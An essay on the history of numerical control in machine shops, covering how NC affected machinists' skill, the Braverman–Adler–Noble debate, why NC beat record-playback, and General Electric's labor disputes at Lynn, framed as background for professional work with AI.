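# Numerical Control, Machinists' Skill and the Lessons for Professional Work with AI

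## Machining by hand and by program

Numerical control (NC) means running a machine tool from coded instructions, at first on punched tape, instead of by hand. Machine tools are the lathes, milling machines and drills that cut metal into precision parts such as gears and engine blocks. In shops that made such parts in small numbers, a skilled worker called a machinist guided the cutting with wheels and levers. The basic machines changed little between 1900 and the Second World War, and NC machines appeared in the years after the war. In May 1955 the trade magazine Modern Machine Shop described an early example, an ordinary four-spindle boring machine with added electronics and a separate cabinet for the tape reader. From the mid-1970s the controller commonly contained a computer, and the technology became known as computer numerical control (CNC).

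Historians, sociologists and economists have long argued about how numerical control affected machinists' skill. A part program, the set of instructions for making a particular part, contains decisions that a machinist used to make at the machine, such as the tool's path, the order of the cuts and the speed. Someone still has to make those decisions, so what happened to skill in any one shop depends on who wrote the program, who could change it, who checked the result and who had decided on that arrangement. Programmers, doctors, mathematicians and writers who work with AI now face similar questions, and there is a longer record of how machine shops dealt with them.

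### From the drawing to the part

Suppose a drawing calls for a steel pin. The raw material is a round bar 2 inches across. The machinist has to reduce its diameter along 6 inches of its length and then make a threaded hole in one end. The drawing gives the finished dimensions and the tolerances, which are the errors the designer will accept, but not the method for making the pin.

The machinist starts by planning the order of the cuts. Heavy cuts heat the bar and can bend it, so rough cuts come before fine ones. The machinist then chooses the cutting tools and clamps the bar in the chuck, the set of jaws that spins it on a lathe. The machinist also decides how far the bar should stick out of the chuck, because a long unsupported bar flexes away from the tool. The next choices are the speed, which is how fast the bar turns, and the feed, which is how far the tool advances along it. The machinist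 then starts cutting, and watches, listens, measures and corrects as the work proceeds.

Much of this last stage is hard to put into words. Hungwe (1999), in *Becoming a Machinist in a Changing Industry*, observed and interviewed 13 machinists over twelve weeks in a shop where an American carmaker made prototype parts. One machinist, John, was milling a steel block from an engineer's sketch. When Hungwe asked how much metal he would take off at a time, John said it depended on how it felt. He set a depth of half an inch, turned a wheel to move the cutter along, and watched whether the cutter dropped, which would mean the cut was too heavy. On a lathe, he estimated the speed from experience and checked it by the color of the chips, because blue chips meant the tool was getting too hot and would break down.

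The trade also required book learning. In *Technology and Productivity*, Peter Downs (1981), a machinist in St. Louis, listed practical mechanics, algebra and trigonometry, blueprint reading, precision measurement and the properties of metals and their alloys. He explained that a machinist needed these subjects both to carry out a job and to catch errors in its specifications. An apprenticeship at the carmaker took 8,000 hours on the shop floor, over 80 percent of them on hand-guided machines.

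Before NC, the work of turning a drawing into a finished part could be divided among several people. In the conventional process that Downs describes, a planner worked out the steps, a layout worker marked the cuts on the metal, a setter prepared the machine and an operator ran it. Many shops combined two or three of these jobs, and in small shops the operator often did much of the setting up. In other shops the operator only loaded the metal and started the cycle. Any comparison of skill before and after NC therefore depends heavily on which of these shops it uses as the baseline.

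### The same pin on tape

Under NC the planning has to be complete before the cutting starts. The part programmer, often in an office away from the machines, works from the same drawing but describes the pin mathematically. Every point the tool must reach becomes a pair of coordinates, one for distance from the bar's axis and one for distance along it, and every movement becomes a line of code. In a common form of the code, T picks a tool, S sets the turning speed, G0 moves the tool rapidly through the air and G1 moves it in a straight line while it cuts. The line "G1 Z-6.0 F0.010" would move the tool 6 inches along the bar at 0.010 inch per turn.

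In the firms Downs knew, the planner still selected the tools, speeds and feeds, the programmer translated them, and a keypunch operator prepared the tape. A setter, or often the machine's operator, then mounted the tools and clamps. The setter has to put the bar in the exact position the program was written for, because if it sits a tenth of an inch too far along, every cut along its length will be a tenth of an inch out. Once the operator presses the start button, the controller reads the tape and moves the tool using servomechanisms, which are motors that measure and correct their own position.

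The first run of a new program is called the prove-out. The operator runs it slowly and stays ready to stop, because a misplaced decimal point can drive a tool into the chuck. On a tape machine, the operator normally has to go back to the programmer for a new tape to fix an error in the geometry. The operator's one means of correction at the machine is the override, unless someone has disabled it. This control slows down or speeds up the programmed cut.

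NC machines still needed attention after their programs had been proved. According to Downs, NC milling machines at the aircraft maker McDonnell-Douglas kept the pattern of a part but let its thickness vary, and the company inspected every part before use. He thought that NC machines needed adjusting by hand so often that only very skilled operators were trained to run them. He judged that the operator's job required more skill than before, the setter's perhaps less, and the tool and die maker's less, because the fixtures that hold the work on an NC machine were much simpler. Downs was writing from his own experience and from talks with machinists in one city, so his account is weak evidence about the industry. But it does explain how NC could affect machinists' skill differently depending on their job, even within one plant.

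### A computer in the controller

*Labor Market Effects of Machine Tool Automation*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, dates the wide commercial availability of CNC to the late 1970s. For the shop floor, the important difference from tape was that the controller stores the program, so a person standing at the machine can change a line between one part and the next, or write the whole program there. This made shop-floor programming practical, but employers could still have office staff write the programs, as they had for the tape machines.

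The carmaker's shop used several arrangements at once when Hungwe was there in the late 1990s. Bill, a toolmaker, wrote programs with pencil, paper and calculator. To cut a chamfer, a sloped edge, he used a single code with an angle of 45 degrees and a depth of sixty thousandths of an inch, instead of programming three separate straight movements. People in his part of the shop usually ran the programs they had written.

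Dan, also a toolmaker, sat at a graphics terminal, where he identified the features to cut, picked tools from icons and decided the sequence. The computer then generated the code. The shop used this system for complex parts on machines with four or more directions of motion. Dan said that writing a program by hand for a machine with five would take years. Other machinists tested his programs on the shop floor and found errors in almost every new one. They corrected the simpler errors themselves and took the harder ones back to him.

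Operators whose programs had run for months had far less to do, and Hungwe learned little about skill from watching one of them. The same job title thus covered both the demanding work of proving out a new program and the much lighter work of running it afterwards.

In the early years of NC, salaried office staff in this shop wrote the programs and hourly workers ran them. The machinists regarded programming as part of their trade and eventually won the work through union negotiations.

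The table shows who could do each step in making the pin. The last column applies when the person at the CNC machine also programs it.

| Step | By hand | NC with office programming | CNC with shop-floor programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan the order of cuts | Machinist, or a planner | Planner or part programmer | Operator |
| Choose the tools | Machinist, or a planner | Planner or part programmer | Operator |
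| Mount the tools and hold the bar | Machinist or setter | Setter or operator | Operator or setter |
| Set speed and feed | Machinist | Planner or part programmer | Operator |
| Move the tool | Machinist, by wheel and lever | Controller | Controller |
| Watch and listen | Machinist | Operator | Operator |
| Measure | Machinist and inspector | Operator and inspector | Operator and inspector |
| Correct | Machinist, during the cut | Operator by override; part programmer by new tape | Operator, by override or by editing the program |

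### Setting the speed and the feed

Handbooks recommend a cutting speed for each combination of metal and tool, as the length of surface that should pass the tool each minute. Take 300 feet a minute for the pin. The bar is 2 inches across, so one turn carries π × 2, or about 6.28 inches, of surface past the tool. Three hundred feet is 3,600 inches. The bar should therefore turn at

12 × 300 / (π × 2) ≈ 573 revolutions a minute.

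At a feed of 0.010 inch per turn the tool advances 5.73 inches a minute, and the 6-inch cut takes about 63 seconds.

Suppose the operator hears chatter, a vibration between tool and metal that leaves ripples on the surface. Setting the feed override to 80 percent reduces the advance to about 4.6 inches a minute, or 0.008 inch per turn. The cut then takes about 79 seconds, some 16 seconds longer than before, which adds about 26 minutes over 100 parts.

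Deciding to turn the knob takes a good deal of skill, even though turning it takes none. The operator has to recognize the sound as chatter and have some idea of the cause, which may be the feed, the speed, a worn tool or a badly supported bar. The operator also has to know how smooth the surface must be, since 26 minutes of machine time may cost more or less than a few rejected pins.

A slower feed may not be the right remedy. Slowing the rotation instead can make matters worse if the tool keeps advancing at the same number of inches per minute. At 80 percent of the programmed speed and an unchanged feed of 5.73 inches per minute, the tool would advance 0.0125 inch per turn, 25 percent more than the programmer intended. Mike, one of the carmaker's programming machinists, told Hungwe that anyone who slows the speed must also slow the feed, or the tool will dig in.

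Hungwe watched two machinists deal with chatter. Tom, an apprentice, was running a new program written by his trainer, Bill. The program was for boring (finishing a hole to a precise size) at 1,200 revolutions a minute. Tom disliked the sound, tried higher and lower feeds, and stopped the machine. His slide-rule chart gave 1,900 for that steel, so he suspected they were running too slowly. Bill replied that the chart was for ideal conditions, whereas this was a long, thin bar with little support. They could not change how the machine held it, so they carried on. The part came out a little bumpy, and Tom improved it later on a hand-guided lathe, where he could hold it better.

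The formula for speed uses the bar's diameter and the recommended surface speed, but not how far the bar sticks out. Bill knew from experience to consider that too, though neither he nor the override could fix the problem. His diagnosis was still useful because it stopped Tom from raising the speed based on a chart.

For the threaded hole in the end of the pin, the machinist must instead know when to leave the override alone. The tap, the tool that cuts the thread, must advance exactly one thread per turn, or 0.0625 inch for 16 threads to the inch. An override of 80 percent would reduce the advance to 0.05 inch while the thread kept pulling the tap forward at the full rate. Mark, who was learning to run CNC machines at the carmaker, warned that the tap would snap. On a hand-guided machine he had matched feed to speed by feel, but on CNC he needed a formula, and he had to ask two colleagues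 before he could apply it to both inch and metric threads.

Management can lock the override, which protects the tool and the part during tapping. But during the long cut on the pin, a locked override means the operator must either let the machine chatter or stop it and fetch someone authorized to change the program. If that person takes half an hour to arrive, the shop loses more time than the slower feed would have added to all 100 parts. A manager might still prefer the lock, perhaps because every part must follow an approved process, or because operators could use the knob to set an easier pace.

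Suspicion about pace influenced who got access to the machines. Hungwe retells a case from the labor researcher Harley Shaiken's 1984 study of automation, in which managers at a large airline kept machinists out of NC programming courses. The machinists got hold of the manuals, studied them at home for several weeks, and began to write their own programs. They made parts more efficiently with these than with the programs non-machinists sent them, and they spotted errors in the manufacturers' manuals. Management then fitted switches that locked the programming features on the shop floor. In Shaiken's reading, managers had realized that workers who could raise output could also lower it during a dispute. At the carmaker, by contrast, Dan and his fellow programmers chose starting values for speed and feed, and the operator had the final say.

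### Three meanings of deskilling

Deskilling is a fall in the knowledge or judgment that work requires, and upskilling is a rise. Writers on NC apply both words to a single job, to the average across a workforce, and to one person's abilities. Skill can rise in one of these senses while it falls in another.

A hypothetical shop shows how average skill, measured in years of training, can rise even when some workers move to less skilled jobs. The shop employs four machinists, whose job takes four years to learn, and six loaders, whose job takes six months. The average is 1.9 years. The owner then buys NC machines and dismisses the loaders. Two of the machinists become programmers, a job that takes five years to learn, and the other two become operators, a job that takes one year. The average is now 3 years. The workforce has been upskilled, although the two operators' new job requires only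 a quarter of the training their old one did. The whole rise is a composition effect, which means that it comes from a change in the mix of jobs. If the loaders had stayed, the average would have fallen to 1.5 years.

The two new operators still know everything they knew before. Hungwe quotes an English machinist who went through such a move after seventeen years in the trade and told Shaiken that he still had the knowledge and the skill but no use for either. He had kept his skill, at least up to then, although his job now required less of it. Whether people lose abilities that their job no longer requires is a separate question, and so is whether CNC work builds new abilities.

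For *Technical and Symbolic Knowledge in CNC Machining*, Martin and Beach (1992) gave paper-and-pencil tasks to 30 machinists, 8 machine operators and 7 engineers to look for changes in thinking that might come with CNC. Tasks like these show ability more directly than a job description does. However, the study compared different people at one moment, and the groups also differed in schooling and experience, so it cannot prove that the machines changed any of them.

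Training time is also an imperfect measure of skill. Adler (1990), in *Marx, Machines, and Skill*, points out that skill in the economic sense can diverge from skill in the technical sense. If teaching improves, people reach the same ability in less time, so measured skill falls even though ability hasn't changed. Official job grades are no more reliable. Adler (2004), in *Skill Trends Under Capitalism and the Socialisation of Production*, notes that employers often class very complex work as unskilled because the people who do it have low status, and that organized workers can get their jobs classified as more skilled.

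### Braverman and his critics

The best-known account of NC as deskilling comes from Harry Braverman, an American Marxist who had worked in the metal trades. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), he argued that managers under capitalism separate the planning of work from its execution. They move the planning to an office and leave the shop floor with simpler tasks that cheaper, more replaceable workers can do. NC was one of his main examples. Braverman accepted that a machinist could have learned to write the programs and kept the whole job, so he did not think the machine itself required the split. In his view, employers seldom allowed this because dividing the job made the labor cheaper and weakened workers' control over production.

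The economic reasoning behind this is older than Braverman. In 1832 Charles Babbage, the British mathematician and designer of calculating machines, observed that a manufacturer who divides a job can buy exactly the amount of skill that each part needs, whereas a worker who does the whole job must be skilled enough for its hardest part. Cutting the 100 pins takes about an hour and three quarters, and on Babbage's reasoning an employer should not want to pay a machinist's wage for time in which the controller moves the tool. But the employer saves money only if nothing goes wrong in that time that only a machinist would notice, such as the bar beginning to chatter.

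Braverman's claim also extended well beyond the machine shop. Adler quotes him on "the incessant lowering of the working class as a whole". This is deskilling in the second sense, and a case study of one divided job cannot establish it, however clear the managers' intentions were. The growth of office work does not refute Braverman either, because he held that managers were breaking up clerical work in the same way.

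Other writers think that automation generally raises the skill that work requires. Paul Adler, a management scholar, argues that engineers automate the easier functions first and leave people with those that are harder to build into a machine, such as control and fault handling. He also argues that faster technical change exposes workers to more new equipment and methods, so they need broader knowledge. Adler (1987), in *Automation and skill*, adds that the idea of skill has to widen to include responsibility, procedural expertise and teamwork. An operator who calls the programmer before a bad program ruins a batch uses skill in this wider sense, even if they hardly touch the metal.

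Adler's first reason assumes that tasks that are difficult for a machine also take a person a long time to learn. Adler himself gives exceptions. People easily handle floppy materials and recognize shapes by sight, but these tasks were very hard to automate in 1990, which helped low-skilled jobs such as machine feeding survive in the gaps of automated systems. The argument therefore has to be made again whenever machines take over a new kind of function. The wider definition of skill carries a different risk. If responsibility counts as skill, a job can appear to gain skill because the worker now takes the blame for expensive mistakes, even if the worker has no more knowledge or authority than before.

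Critics of both views deny that there is any single direction. Employers can design jobs around the same machine in several ways, and they choose according to their products, the labor market, the strength of the union and their own beliefs about workers. The carmaker's shop moved from office programming to programming by machinists. Chiles (1986) compared the use of NC in Britain and Germany and found that German companies made more use of higher-level skills on the shop floor. Such differences are hard to explain if the machine determines how the job is designed. They also count against the strongest version of Braverman's argument, because German employers had the same interest in cheap labor.

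Adler and Borys (1989), in *Automation and Skill*, counted three generations of research on NC. Braverman's 1974 book had drawn attention to deskilling, and the historian David Noble carried that argument into a full history of NC in 1984. Replies to Braverman that stressed employers' choices appeared during the same decade. Adler's 1987 review of the field found that the most recent work, from several countries, favored the view that skills were being upgraded. But Adler and Borys (1994), in *A Portrait of the Relationship between Mechanization and Work*, still described "a wide and confusing array of findings", which they blamed partly on a lack of large studies comparing how mechanized an industry was with what its work was like.

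Adler's objection to Noble applies to much of this literature. Noble found managers who wanted to take control away from machinists, but it is much harder to show that this wish counted for more than cost and performance when firms chose their machines, and Adler does not think Noble showed it. The emphasis on choice also leaves out the competition employers face. If operators who can program save more by reducing idle time and spoiled parts than they cost in training and wages, shops that use them will tend to win orders from shops that do not. If they cost more than they save, competition will push even employers who would have preferred something else toward the divided shop that Braverman described.

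## Why numerical control was chosen over record-playback

In the years after the Second World War, engineers in the United States and Canada built record-playback systems as an alternative to numerical control (NC). These systems recorded a machinist's movements while making a first part and then repeated them. Noble argued in *Forces of Production* (1984) that American industry dropped record-playback largely because it left machinists and their unions with too much control over production. If he is right, managers were taking planning away from the shop floor when they chose NC, before anyone had to decide who would program the machines.

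### Recording a machinist

Several inventors had the idea at about the same time. Leif Eric de Neergaard of Manhasset, New York, applied for a patent in 1945 and coined the name. In 1946 Lowell Holmes and Lawrence Peaslee, two young engineers at General Electric in Schenectady, New York, were looking for new uses for wartime electronics. Holmes had read "Machines Without Men", an article in *Fortune* that November by the Canadian inventor Eric Leaver and J. J. Brown. He found it inspiring, although it did not explain how to build such machines.

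The first experiment at General Electric used a magnetic wire to record the number of turns a motor made, then played the recording back to make the motor repeat them. A wire could hold only one channel, so the engineers switched to magnetic tape and widened it to hold four. On a machine tool, a device on each moving part turned its motion into an electrical signal, which was stored on the tape. During playback, servomechanisms moved the machine to match the signal. In 1947 the system reproduced movements to within a thousandth of an inch, which was as accurate as the tracer machines then on sale, in which a stylus follows the outline of a template and the cutter copies its path.

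Leaver showed his own system the same year, on a small lathe. Brown later recalled that Leaver had tried control by numbers on punched tape and rejected it as too expensive and complex. Leaver and his partner, the engineer George Mounce, had started their small company with $10,000 and could not afford the patents that would have protected its lead.

To automate the steel pin by record-playback, a machinist would make the first one much as before, with the tape running. The tape would capture both the machinist's deliberate choices and the small adjustments that skilled people make without thinking, such as allowing for tool wear. Nobody would have to write down coordinates. If a cut went wrong, the machinist could erase it and record it again. An editor could also remove the pauses when the machinist stopped to measure or look at the drawing. Holmes was working on a way to record slowly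 and play back fast.

In NC, a part programmer has to imagine every cut beforehand and describe it exactly, and finds the mistakes only at the prove-out. Noble compares NC to the Jacquard loom, for which someone worked out the pattern on graph paper and punched it into cards, and record-playback to the reproducing piano, which replayed a particular pianist's performance. NC therefore needed people who knew geometry and could put machining knowledge into formal instructions, while record-playback needed people who could already make the part. But recording tied up a production machine, and it could capture only movements that a person or a tracer could make.

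Harry Palmer, Holmes's boss, called record-playback a "multiplier for the few outstanding machinists" and expected it to let employers hire less skilled and cheaper operators for production. Orrin Livingston, the consulting engineer on the project, thought this an important advantage. The designers of record-playback were not trying to protect machinists' jobs, and like most designers of NC, they assumed that once a good tape existed, an unskilled person could load and unload the machine. They gave little thought to what would happen when the next bar was harder or the tool duller than during the recording.

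Record-playback would still have needed a new recording for every new part and every design change, so some machinists would have kept a central job. Noble thinks unions could have held on to this work more easily than NC programming, because it used their members' existing skills and managers could not so easily call it a new function outside union rules. He has a little direct evidence from Britain, where in 1968 Erik Christenson, a technical consultant with the Trades Union Congress, found six record-playback jig borers (machines for making very accurately placed holes) in use. The machinists had kept control of the work and their old pay scale, but Christenson doubted that this would last, since most firms wanted to move decisions about the work to the planning department.

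### The Air Force and MIT

NC began with John Parsons, a manufacturer of helicopter rotor blades. He had used punched-card equipment to calculate where to drill holes in a template so that they followed the curve of a blade. The next step was to send the numbers straight to the machine. According to Hamilton (1997), in *Continuous Path*, a history of automatic control in Britain, the US Air Force gave Parsons a 21-month, $200,000 contract in 1949. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) soon took over the development, and by 1951 it had forced Parsons out.

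Jet engines gave the Air Force a practical reason to be interested in NC. They made combat aircraft faster, which put more stress on the frames, and designers responded with structural parts in more complex shapes. *Numerical Control Programming*, a university teaching text, gives this as the origin of the military demand for NC. In 1952 MIT demonstrated a converted Cincinnati milling machine that followed numerical instructions. According to the MIT Science Reporter film *Automatically Programmed Tools* (1959), such machines reached aircraft production floors about two years before the film was made.

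Thomas Edwards, an experienced metalworking engineer whom the Air Force had assigned to monitor the MIT project, preferred record-playback. MIT's system needed about 15,000 commands a minute, and Edwards thought digital control made sense for jobs that needed 100 or fewer. Recording the first piece would avoid both the calculations and the high-speed computer. He proposed making the recordings on an "indicer", a small office version of a milling machine, to avoid tying up a production machine.

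William Pease, who directed the MIT project, replied that Edwards's doubts rested on the difficulty of preparing tapes and that nobody had studied this adequately. Edwards's superior, Joseph Columbro, sided with Edwards but later recalled that senior officers knew little about the technology and felt they had already invested too much in NC. The Air Force was also paying for Whirlwind, MIT's digital computer, as part of its air defense program. The arguments that Noble reports from this dispute were about cost, computers and who knew more about machining, and none concerned unions or the control of machinists.

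Edwards did get one contract for record-playback. In 1951 Lockheed wanted a milling machine for aircraft skins with five axes of motion, and the machine-tool builder Giddings and Lewis won the order with a design that used General Electric's system. General Electric never sold another full record-playback system. But after seeing the MIT demonstration, Gordon Jones of Giddings and Lewis decided to keep the magnetic tape and have a computer produce it from numerical data. The machine that Lockheed showed the Air Force in 1955 therefore used a form of NC.

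The Air Force then bought 63 new numerically controlled milling machines, paid to convert 42 older ones, and put them in its contractors' factories. Jack Rosenberg, who designed one of the competing control systems, estimated that this brought public spending on NC to over $62 million. Before then, he recalled, MIT's work had not convinced any aerospace company to risk its own money. Harry Ankeney of Giddings and Lewis remembered that no aircraft builder had "the slightest confidence in the concept".

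This weakens the most obvious explanation for the failure of record-playback, that nobody wanted to buy it. Hardly anybody wanted to buy NC either until the government offered to pay. After that, the government's money was reason enough for a supplier to prefer NC, whatever its views on labor. General Electric and a partner won the orders for the controls on 55 of the 105 machines.

The Air Force also influenced what kind of NC the industry developed. It wanted contractors to be able to move work between plants, so it insisted on a common programming language, APT, which could describe parts for five-axis machines but required a large computer. The US Office of Technology Assessment (1984) reported in *Programmable Automation Industries* that the Defense Department had paid to develop NC, required its main aerospace contractors to use it and encouraged the use of APT. Small firms had trouble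 affording this technology. At hearings in 1971, the Small Business Administration learned that 95 percent of small businesses had no NC machine. However, in Kuttner and Fallows's exchange of letters about Noble's book, the president of one tool shop later maintained that NC had become mainly a tool for job shops.

### What General Electric's engineers remembered

Noble begins his argument about control with the strike of January 1946, when the United Electrical Workers stopped General Electric's plants across the country. In Schenectady, 15,000 members of the local walked out, office workers joined them, and pickets kept even maintenance engineers out. The company settled in March and later acknowledged that the union had won. Lemuel Boulware, the vice president who then reshaped its labor policy, reportedly told managers that employees had got the idea "that they were in the driver's seat"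 and that this had to be reversed. Disputes over faster machine speeds and piece rates continued for years, many of them in the division where Holmes and Peaslee worked. The two engineers did their own machining for the recordings and never told the union about the project.

The strike may well explain why General Electric's management was keen on automation in 1946. It does not explain a preference for NC, because management approved a record-playback project in the months after the strike. If a wish for control turned people against record-playback, it must have done so later, when they realized how much the system depended on machinists.

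The engineers' recollections suggest that some people preferred NC because it gave management more control over the work. Earl Troup, who worked on industrial applications at General Electric, said that record-playback left the machinist in control of feeds, speeds, the number of cuts and output. With NC, he said, that control passed to management, "and why shouldn't we have control over it?" John Dutcher, a consulting engineer, had designed an automatic grinding machine for Bethlehem Steel after its managers complained that operators would finish only so many rolls a day, say eight, no matter what. He said record-playback could not have solved that problem. Livingston said managers liked NC because they could sit in their offices and write down what they wanted without having to "get your hands dirty, or argue".

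Several of the engineers also remembered a visitor from a leading machine-tool company joking that he wanted a machine that followed the rule "Do what I say, not what I do". Noble thinks the visitor wanted a machine that could do more than repeat what a machinist could already do by hand, and that would obey management instead of copying the workers. The wording easily fits the technical meaning, since a recording is limited to what someone did. The meaning about management is Noble's interpretation, and the support for it comes from what Troup and Dutcher said rather than from the joke.

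Noble's main witnesses for the Schenectady story are engineers and marketing people, not the shop-floor workers on whom Hamilton complains he largely relied. They had little reason to exaggerate management's hostility to labor, so their testimony deserves some weight. But Holmes was speaking thirty years after the event, and such memories can be unreliable about the order in which things happened. Palmer, for example, recalled that General Electric stopped pushing record-playback after accepting a multimillion-dollar order for NC equipment in 1949. Yet its staff were still recommending record-playback to the Air Force in 1951, and that order came only after the demonstration of 1955.

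### The technical case against record-playback

The same witnesses also gave reasons that had nothing to do with labor. A servomechanism never follows its signal perfectly, and General Electric's system used servomechanisms both to record and to play back. Suppose each stage can be wrong by 0.001 inch. A tape made from numbers goes through only the playback stage. A recorded tape goes through both, so the total error could reach 0.002 inch, or typically about 0.0014 inch if the two errors are independent:

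√(0.001² + 0.001²) ≈ 0.0014.

The accuracy General Electric achieved in 1947 was good enough for much ordinary work, but Ankeney remembered a "mania for accuracy" among aircraft customers. They wanted tolerances ten or twenty times finer than the best machine could hold, and they rejected anything known to lose accuracy from the start.

A machinist can coordinate perhaps three axes by hand, whereas NC could in principle control any number. Hamilton considers this one of the main reasons record-playback lost support. The machinist's limit was a serious objection for Lockheed's five-axis mill and for turbine blades, whose shapes came from mathematical theory, but it mattered much less for other work. Noble estimates that a machinist could do more than 90 percent of metalworking. David Gossard, an engineer who tried to revive record-playback in the late 1960s, estimated that 80 percent of the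 uses of NC outside aerospace needed two axes plus limited control of a third, or less.

Hamilton also points out that a system that reproduces one machinist's skill will reproduce that machinist's mistakes too. But under numerical control, a wrong number in a part program also spoils every part, and the machinists Hungwe watched found errors in almost every new program. A fair comparison would look at how errors are found before production begins under each system, and nobody appears to have made one in the 1950s.

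Record-playback was also unfinished. In early demonstrations, the engineers struggled to stop and restart a recording without losing synchronization, and they could show control of only two axes. Some visitors thought its roughly 200 vacuum tubes made it too complicated for a shop. Others asked why anyone would record a template when a tracer could keep using it. Holmes had solutions to most of these problems but ran out of money to build them, and around 1950 the company moved him to other work. He concluded that the system was ahead of its time "in that no one wanted it". Palmer was less sure that no one wanted it. General Electric had shown it to machine-tool builders, who did not want to make their own designs obsolete, and he believed the shops that might have bought it never heard of it.

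Later attempts failed for similarly mixed reasons. De Neergaard went to work for the Gisholt Machine Tool Company, where his assistant Hans Trechsel built a unit on which machinists could prepare tapes away from the lathe. American trade journals praised it. Then de Neergaard died, the machine-tool industry went into a slump and another firm took over Gisholt. Warner and Swasey, in Cleveland, sold a few lathes that stored each acceptable cut at the push of a button, but its managers did not think the firm could maintain the electronics. Noble's own account of these cases includes plenty of ordinary business trouble, which is an alternative to his larger explanation in terms of "social power".

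J. Francis Reintjes worked on the MIT project and took part in many of the decisions he describes in *Numerical Control* (1991). He presents NC as a technique that MIT pioneered and perfected over two decades of engineering. His account helps balance Noble's, since Noble distrusted the aims of the people he wrote about. It also agrees with the documents Noble quotes, in which the MIT engineers come across as enthusiastic about digital methods rather than hostile to machinists. However, the engineers' motives cannot settle why NC was chosen over record-playback, because the engineers did not decide what the Air Force would pay for or how a factory would use the machines.

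Hamilton concludes that the prospect of more managerial control "merely added appeal to an already compelling technology". He notes that tests had demonstrated NC's technical superiority by the mid-1960s. His main figures come from a 1963 survey of 17 British installations, where parts made by NC took roughly half as much machine time and money as parts made by conventional methods. But the survey compared NC with hand-guided and other conventional machines, not with record-playback, and it came a decade after the Air Force chose NC. By then NC had received years of public funding that record-playback never did.

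Britain offers a better test, because British firms did not have to satisfy the US Air Force or support APT. Four of them developed automatic controls in the mid-1950s, and three chose numerical methods. The fourth, the machine-tool maker Alfred Herbert, built a record-playback prototype but dropped it as too primitive to sell. Ferranti, the leading British developer, wanted NC because a local shortage of skilled machinists had left it with a backlog of radar parts. It claimed that NC cut the time needed to make one such part from 300 hours to a couple of hours. An employer in that position would want to reduce its need for skilled labor even if it had excellent relations with its machinists. The British evidence is not fully independent, though, because Ferranti's engineers had visited MIT before they started.

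### Japan's cheaper machines

Versions of NC other than the American one were also possible. Albert Thomas, an independent inventor from Virginia, designed a control around step motors, which turn by a fixed amount for each electrical pulse, so 500 pulses should produce 500 steps. This is called an open-loop system because nothing measures the machine's actual position and reports it back to the controller. It saves a good deal of equipment, but if a heavy cut makes the motor miss a step, the error goes undetected and the following cuts are out of place. American builders mostly stayed with the closed-loop design that MIT had developed for the Air Force, which used sensors to detect and correct position errors. Thomas never got his system into commercial use.

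Japanese builders chose cheaper open-loop control, which 90 percent of Japanese machines used by 1972, according to figures Noble cites. Small customers became important as computers lowered the price of control, but the major American builders neglected them in the 1970s. The Office of Technology Assessment attributes this to strong sales to large firms and to the builders' view that small firms were unreliable and technically unsophisticated. Japanese companies increased their share of the American market over the same years. In 1982 Japan overtook the United States as the largest producer of NC machine tools, and it kept that position for 27 years, according to the Japanese builders' association's *Progress of Japan's Machine Tool Industry* (JMTBA, 2024).

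This supports Noble's complaint that military requirements pushed American builders toward machines too elaborate for most shops, but it gives less support to the idea that those shops had been waiting for record-playback. Japan's cheap machines still ran on numerical programs, as did the simpler American machines of the 1960s, which moved a tool from point to point and outsold aerospace machines by about ten to one. Gossard was surprised to learn in 1980 that some Japanese shops were using a version of his method, in which a machinist makes a program by simulating the cuts on a screen. But most buyers free of the Air Force's requirements chose a less expensive form of NC.

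Record-playback did succeed in industrial robots. With the robots that the American company Unimation sold from 1961, a worker guided the arm through a job such as spot welding or spray painting, and the robot then repeated the motions. Joseph Engelberger, the company's founder, had looked into numerical control in 1959 and found it too expensive and difficult. Managers often told him that workers would record a slow pace on purpose, but factories still bought the robots. Distrust of workers evidently did not rule out record-playback where numerical control was impractical.

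### The evidence for control

The best evidence that managers would pay extra for control comes from Ford in the late 1960s. Ralph Kuhn, a supervisor in the tool and die shop in Dearborn, Michigan, spent a few hours teaching two machinists to write simple NC programs with a calculator and five or six commands. He then compared their tapes for three typical parts with tapes the programming office had made using Ford's own computer language. The machinists' method cost 20 percent as much and took a quarter of the time. The shop used it for a year and a half. Then, as contract talks approached, the union insisted that its members keep the programming work. Ford refused and eventually ordered Kuhn to return to the programming office's method.

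Kuhn also tried something close to record-playback. Ford already made full-size models of its car parts, so in 1972 he traced a cast of a window regulator with an inspection machine that turned its probe's movements into an NC tape. He made the tape and started cutting within ten minutes, whereas the office method could take days. Ford abandoned this method as well.

Noble got these stories largely from Kuhn, who believed that the company's engineers had been "blowing it" for twenty years, and Ford published nothing on the experiments. The engineers also had their jobs and an expensive programming language to defend, so the union was not the only obstacle. Still, this is the kind of case needed to answer Adler's objection, because the cheaper option would have given management less control, and the company apparently chose control. The case also shows that machinists could program NC machines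 without recording. Ford's managers already had NC and were deciding who would write the programs.

The record supports a weaker claim than Noble's about the choice between the two technologies in the 1950s. Some of the people who built and sold the controls liked that NC took decisions away from machinists, and said so. But the Air Force paid for NC before most manufacturers wanted it, and its officers said at the time that they wanted it mainly to make complex aircraft parts and to move work between plants. They also liked the prospect of saving labor. In 1959 General Clarence Irvine welcomed APT partly because it would "do away with the services of many technicians and machinists". By then the Air Force had made its choice, and nobody had paid to find out what a finished record-playback system could do.

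## General Electric's experiment with operator control at Lynn

From 1968 to 1974, General Electric's Pilot Program let the operators of some NC lathes at the company's aircraft engine works in Lynn, Massachusetts, run their part of the shop without a foreman. The lathes stayed largely the same while the operators' authority grew and then shrank, so the case helps separate the effects of the technology from those of how managers organized the work. The main account, in Noble's *Forces of Production*, begins with a dispute about pay.

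### Pay grades and strikes

General Electric put operators of conventional lathes in pay grade R-19 and operators of NC lathes in R-17, two grades lower, although both kinds of machine often made the same parts. The company's negotiators said that the tape replaced the individual's judgment. The operators' union, Local 201 of the International Union of Electrical Workers, replied that NC operators still had to stop the cut to check sizes, allow for tool wear and uneven castings, and catch mistakes in the tapes. The union said that a new program had a more than 90 percent chance of containing an error.

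On October 6, 1964, the NC operators walked out after discovering that the company was secretly paying two of them the R-19 rate. About 600 people joined the strike, which lasted a week. A union researcher then asked how other unions had settled the rate for NC work. It was sometimes the same as the rate for conventional work and sometimes lower, and seemed to depend on how well the local union bargained. On January 22, 1965, Local 201 called the whole plant out on strike, and after 28 days the company agreed to pay NC operators the R-19 rate.

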